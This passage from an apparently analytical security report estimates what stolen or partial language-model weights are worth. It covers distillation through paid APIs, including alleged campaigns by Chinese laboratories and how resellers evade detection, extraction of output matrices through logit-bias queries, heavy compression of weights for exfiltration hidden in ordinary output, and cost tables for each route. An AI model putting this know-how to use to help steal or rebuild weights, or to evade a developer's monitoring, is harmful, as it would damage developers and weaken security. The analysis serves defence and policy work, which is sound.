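where b stands for the quality of the training methods. They estimated k from three generations of Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Reaching the same ability a year later therefore takes less compute by a factor of

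e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

Estimates range from 1 (no improvement) to 50. Most of this uncertainty comes from k, because the Llama 3.1 models alone give a factor of 20 and the Llama 2 models a factor of 4. Tracking the models with the best methods rather than the most capable ones gives a factor of about 9. The forum post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* gives a much higher rate for models that catch up with an earlier one. A commenter objected that this figure partly reflects the inefficiency of some earlier models.

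Partial weights lose value at this rate. Suppose that recovery takes a fraction r of the original compute, and that the compute for training from scratch falls by a factor of g every year. After t years the two are equal, where

t = ln(1/r) / ln(g)

| Yearly fall in compute | r = 0.6 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 6 months | 25 months | 50 months |
| 6-fold | 3 months | 15 months | 31 months |
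| 9-fold | 3 months | 13 months | 25 months |
| 60-fold | 1 or 2 months | 7 months | 13 months |

In the Llama test, restoring scrambled weights took 60% of the original compute. If the compute needed to pretrain an equivalent model falls 6-fold a year, stealing such weights would save no compute over pretraining from scratch after about three months. If restoration took 1% of the original compute (r = 0.01), the thief would keep an advantage for about two and a half years.

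These times are probably too short, because better training text and better optimizers would also speed up a repair, and the attacker may not have access to the newest methods. Improvements to a model's architecture would not speed up a repair, because the stolen layers fix the design. But McCandlish expects progress to accelerate as AI systems do more of the research, which would shorten the times. The repaired model also falls behind the best models in the meantime. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improve each year by about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

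### Distillation scaling laws

In the usual form of distillation, the student sees the probability, p, that the teacher gave to every possible token, and its own probabilities, q, should match. The loss at each position is

−Σ p × ln(q)

summed over the vocabulary, and it is lowest when q equals p.

*Distillation Scaling Laws* measures how much this helps. The researchers trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of web text. They found that a teacher's size and training budget affect the student only through the teacher's own loss. The fitted law is

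L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × (1 + (L_T / (d₁ × L_own))^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁) × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

L_S is the student's loss on real text, and L_T is the teacher's. L_own is the loss the same student would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. N is the student's size, and D is the number of distillation tokens. The other symbols are fitted constants, and their values differ from those in the earlier loss formula.

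Everything after the first L_T measures how badly the student imitates its teacher. The last bracket shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more tokens, so a large student trained on enough tokens comes close to its teacher. The middle bracket compares the teacher's loss with the loss the student could have reached without a teacher. If the teacher is far better, this bracket is close to 1, and the factor L_T^(−c₀) grows as the teacher improves. Past some point, a better teacher therefore produces a worse student, which researchers call the capacity gap.

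Distillation used less compute than ordinary training to reach the same loss only when the teacher already existed or had other uses, and the student's budget was below a threshold that rises with the student's size. Training a teacher for a single student uses more compute than distillation saves. Above the threshold, ordinary training does at least as well, because distillation has no advantage once both methods have enough data. The advantage of starting from stolen layers similarly shrinks with longer training.

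An API customer meets the first condition, because the developer has already trained the teacher. But the students in these experiments saw the teacher's full probabilities on text the researchers chose, while a customer usually sees only the tokens the model sampled. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 20%, estimating that probability with a standard error of one percentage point takes 1,600 samples at that one position, since the standard error from n samples is √(0.2 × 0.8/n). The fitted law would therefore predict too low a loss for a student that learns from answers the customer buys through the API.

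### Distillation through a paid interface

Most APIs charge by the token and limit how many queries a customer can send. At an assumed price of $10 per million output tokens, buying text costs about 17 times as much as training a model with 70 billion parameters on it. That training takes 4.2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, or about $0.58 per million tokens at $2 per chip-hour. The ratio is higher for a smaller student model, because training is cheaper but the text costs the same.

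Buying answers in bulk to train a competing model can also break the developer's rules. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said this violated its terms of service and its ban on commercial access from China. Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US House committee.

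A larger case followed within months. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, according to a news story on the website of the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd. As Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, notes, Anthropic called this the largest known distillation attack against its models. In the table, the last two columns are estimates that assume 2,000 tokens per answer and $10 per million tokens, and leave out the cost of the prompts:

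| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it was after, according to Anthropic | Tokens | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive replies | 0.3 billion | $3,000 |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | 6.8 billion | $68,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Coding agents, tool use | 26 billion | $260,000 |
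| Alibaba | 151 million | Material to improve its Qwen models | 302 billion | $3 million |

Even the largest campaign would have cost only about 2% as much as a training run with 10²⁶ operations. It would have produced about 2% as many tokens as the 15 trillion Meta used to train Llama 3 8B, so it could not have replaced pretraining. The laboratories already had their own models and used Claude's answers to add the abilities that are hardest to learn from web text.

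Some of the methods would also help a thief who lacks the developer's post-training data. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, which provides the grader that reinforcement learning needs. It also asked Claude to write out the step-by-step reasoning behind a finished answer, and Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. According to the story on the Alibaba case, Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed live customer conversations through Claude and trained on its replies. These conversations provide realistic prompts, which are otherwise expensive to write.

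The exchange counts don't show how much ability the students gained. Anthropic says that the rapid progress of these laboratories depends in significant part on American models, but it gives no measurements and uses the claim to argue for export controls. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, note that models distilled from queries alone typically do much worse than their teachers. A controlled test would train the same student with and without a few million of the teacher's answers and compare the scores.

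Detection limits the volume of distillation traffic. Anthropic looks for large numbers of similar prompts from coordinated accounts, and for prompts that try to draw out the model's reasoning. Resellers evade this by spreading the traffic over many accounts and mixing it with ordinary requests. One of their networks ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

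In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic reports early evidence that newer defences have cut the amount of data harvested by 90% to 99%. Even with that reduction, a campaign as large as Alibaba's would collect 1.5 to 15 million exchanges, at least ten times as many as DeepSeek's. The strongest models seem to have been less exposed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, mentions only one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos models.

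### Partial weights combined with bought answers

A thief who has some of the layers can also buy answers from the complete model and train a student model on them. The known layers give the student a better starting point than random weights, and the answers are better training data than web text. Unlike in ordinary distillation, the student also has the same design as the teacher, so it is large enough to match it, and it can use the same vocabulary, so the teacher's tokens need no conversion.

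No experiment seems to have measured how much compute stolen layers and bought answers save together. Suppose that stolen layers alone cut the compute to 30% of training from scratch, and bought answers alone cut it to 50%. If the savings are independent, the thief needs 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%. If the answers only provide what the stolen layers already contain, the thief still needs 30%. The thief could also need less than 15%, for example if a student model must be fairly good before it can learn much from a strong teacher, as the capacity gap suggests.

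The experiments described earlier cover only parts of this comparison. Huang and colleagues mainly varied which layers were missing, while Zhang and colleagues compared different answers for the same damaged model. Measuring how much the partial weights and the answers save together would take four series of runs on one model, with both, with only the weights, with only the answers, and with neither. All the runs would have to continue until they reached the same loss.

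A thief combining repair with distillation would do better to use free web text for most of the repair and buy API answers only for abilities that web text restores badly, such as long reasoning. In the earlier 70-billion-parameter example, the 140-billion-token repair takes about $82,000 of compute, but buying the same number of tokens in API answers would cost $1.4 million.

### Output layers that queries reveal

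One part of a model can be almost free to recover. The last step in a language model multiplies the final vector by the output matrix, W, to give every token in the vocabulary a score:

scores = W × final vector

The model then converts the scores into probabilities. In the first Llama model with 7 billion parameters, the vector has 4,096 entries and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so each list of 32,000 scores is a combination of the same 4,096 columns of W.

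In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) extracted the output matrix W from models they could only query. They collected a list of token scores for each prompt, using more prompts than the model's final hidden vector has entries. Eventually each new list was a linear combination of earlier ones, and the number of independent lists equaled the length of the hidden vector. A standard matrix factorization then gave W, except for an unknown linear mixing of its columns.

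The APIs returned only the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, but they let customers add a bonus to the scores of chosen tokens. A large enough bonus pushed any token into the returned group, so repeated queries could reveal the full list of scores. Carlini and colleagues extracted the complete output matrices of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. For the newer gpt-3.5-turbo, they extracted only the length of the vector, for under $200, and estimated that extracting the full matrix would cost less than $2,000.

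In tests on open models, where the researchers could compare the extracted weights with the real ones, the error was typically at least 100 times smaller than for random weights. They also proved that queries alone can't determine W exactly in a transformer with residual connections, because different matrices can give the same outputs if the earlier layers change to match.

This ambiguity disappears for a thief who has all the other layers. They can run those layers to get the final vector for each prompt, which leaves W as the only unknown in the equation. With the full scores for 4,096 suitable prompts, linear algebra gives the matrix without any training. Withholding only the output matrix would therefore protect very little if the API reveals scores. The matrix is also a small part of the model, about 2% of the 7-billion-parameter Llama and 0.4% of the 65-billion-parameter version.

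After Carlini and colleagues told OpenAI and Google about the attack, both companies changed their APIs so that it either fails or costs more. A thief who can no longer see the scores would have to train a new output matrix. Huang and colleagues' experiments suggest that the output end of the model is among the easier parts to replace.

The attack doesn't extend to layers deeper than the output matrix, so recovering those through an API still requires training. Earlier methods reconstructed whole networks from queries, but those networks were far smaller and simpler, and the methods often relied on tiny changes to the input. A language model accepts only whole tokens, which rules out such changes, and its attention and normalization steps also prevent these methods from working.

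### Taking the whole model in compressed form

A thief facing a limit on uploads can still take every layer of a model by storing each weight in far fewer than the usual 16 bits. Brown and colleagues split the weights into small groups and replaced each group with the nearest entry in a short list of typical groups, then did the same for the remaining error. They compressed the models much further than usual because a thief can accept much more damage and repair it afterwards by training, whereas a developer who compresses a model to run it cheaply needs it to work immediately.

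These are their results for two open models, with MMLU scores on which guessing gets 25:

| Model | Bits per parameter | Compression | Repair tokens | Original MMLU | Repaired MMLU | Rise in loss on web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 8-fold | 1 billion | 56.5 | 55.5 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 14-fold | 1 billion | 56.5 | 54.9 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 28-fold | 1 billion | 56.5 | 48.4 | 0.99 |
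| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5-fold | 50 million | 70.5 | 65.5 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7-fold | 50 million | 70.5 | 61.2 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.5 | 11-fold | 50 million | 70.5 | 48.5 | 0.67 |

After 14-fold compression and repair, the model kept 95% of its original margin over guessing. The repair used about 0.014% of the tokens in the original training run. A model with random weights scored no better than guessing after the same repair, so the ability came from the compressed weights.

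Brown and colleagues describe this result as 16-fold compression with little loss, but the loss on web text rose by 0.41, which means a perplexity about 50% higher. They also did not test long reasoning, which suffered most when other researchers removed layers or weights.

The upper end of their claim, 100-fold compression, has much weaker support. They compressed the weights of Llama 3 70B by a factor of 160, to 0.1 bits per parameter, and found that the weights stayed close to the originals. They did not test whether the compressed model still worked. If language models really store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, as the experiments with synthetic facts suggest, compressing to 0.1 bits would lose most of that knowledge. Their claim that larger models are easier to compress is also based on how close the weights stayed. In the tests of ability, the larger Qwen model did worse at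 similar compression, though it was repaired with only a twentieth as many tokens.

If an upload limit lets a thief take only 10 of the 140 gigabytes in a 70-billion-parameter model, the thief could send 7% of the layers at full precision, leaving 93% of the weights missing (f = 0.93), or the whole model compressed 14-fold. Xu and colleagues found that a model missing 81% of its weights did no better after repair than one trained from scratch. The compressed copy would be far more useful than the partial one if the result for the small Qwen model holds at this size. The share of bytes missing is therefore a poor predictor of the compute and data needed for recovery when the thief can choose what to send.

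Compression also gives the developer less time to notice a theft. Brown and colleagues modelled a thief who hides the weights in a service's ordinary output of text and images. They assumed that the stolen model has 1.8 trillion parameters and that the developer has a 0.1% chance of detecting the theft each day. On their assumptions, the transfer takes 118 days without compression, and the developer has an 11% chance of catching it. With 14-fold compression, the transfer takes about 8 days, and the chance is below 1%. They also assumed that a partial copy is far less valuable than a complete one, but did not test this.

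The defences that Brown and colleagues tested made little difference to an attacker's costs. Training the weights to be harder to compress increased the compressed size by only 3% to 10%. They also tried rotating the attention matrices at regular intervals, which is similar to the transforms that Long and colleagues use. An attacker could undo the rotation for a single layer with a standard factorization and a few dozen training steps. Restoring the whole model at once was much harder, which fits the large amount of retraining that Long and colleagues found necessary. Brown and colleagues prefer hidden watermarks, which help to trace a stolen model but don't make it harder to use.

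### The routes compared for one model

The running example allows a rough comparison in dollars. The model has 70 billion parameters, its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, and the thief lacks a tenth of the weights. The comparison rests on these assumptions:

- A chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and costs $2 an hour, so 10²⁴ operations cost $1.4 million.
- Bought answers cost $10 per million tokens and have 2,000 tokens each. Prompts and web text are free.
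- The buyer trains on each answer once, and the developer does not cut off access.
- Distillation starts from a free public model with 70 billion parameters, except in the row for random weights.
- Training updates every weight. The repair of a compressed copy needs as many tokens per parameter as it did for Qwen2-1.5B.
- Staff, failed experiments, post-training and the theft itself cost nothing.

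| Route | Training tokens | Compute | Bought answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining with the developer's methods | 15 trillion | $8.8 million | none | $8.8 million |
| Pretraining a year later, with 6-fold better methods | varies | $1.5 million | none | $1.5 million |
| Distillation from 16 million exchanges | 32 billion | $19,000 | $320,000 | $340,000 |
| Distillation from 151 million exchanges | 302 billion | $180,000 | $3 million | $3.2 million |
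| Distillation into random weights, 20 tokens per parameter | 1.4 trillion | $820,000 | $14 million | $15 million |
| Recovery, 20 tokens per missing parameter | 140 billion | $82,000 | none | $82,000 |
| Recovery, 214 tokens per missing parameter | 1.5 trillion | $880,000 | none | $880,000 |
| Recovery with 20 tokens, then 16 million exchanges | 172 billion | $100,000 | $320,000 | $420,000 |
| Repair of a complete copy at 14-fold compression | 47 billion | $27,000 | none | $27,000 |

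The routes produce models of different quality. Pretraining reaches the original's level by definition. The methods in the first two distillation rows produce a public model with some added skills, which may be all that a competitor wants. Recovery might reach a loose target with 20 tokens per missing parameter, while 214 is a more cautious guess for reaching the original loss. The figure for a compressed copy is probably the least reliable, because it is extrapolated from a model about a fortieth of the size.

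On these numbers, repair is the cheapest option for someone who already holds 90% of the weights, and buying every training token through an API costs more than pretraining. At 214 tokens per missing parameter, recovery costs f × $8.8 million, where f is the fraction of the weights that is missing. A year later, when training from scratch costs $1.5 million, repairing the old model is cheaper only if less than about 17% of it is missing. The same limit would apply immediately to a thief whose training methods were already six times as efficient as the developer's.

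As models get larger, the cost of distillation rises much more slowly than the costs of pretraining and recovery. At the same chip price, a pretraining run of 10²⁶ operations costs $140 million. Recovery would cost $1.3 million or $14 million, using the ratios of 0.9% and 10% that the two token rules give for the example. Buying 151 million answers would still cost about $3 million if the price per token stayed the same. A competitor with a good model of its own might therefore prefer to buy answers even if it could obtain most of the weights, unless the developer's defences reduced the number of answers it could collect.
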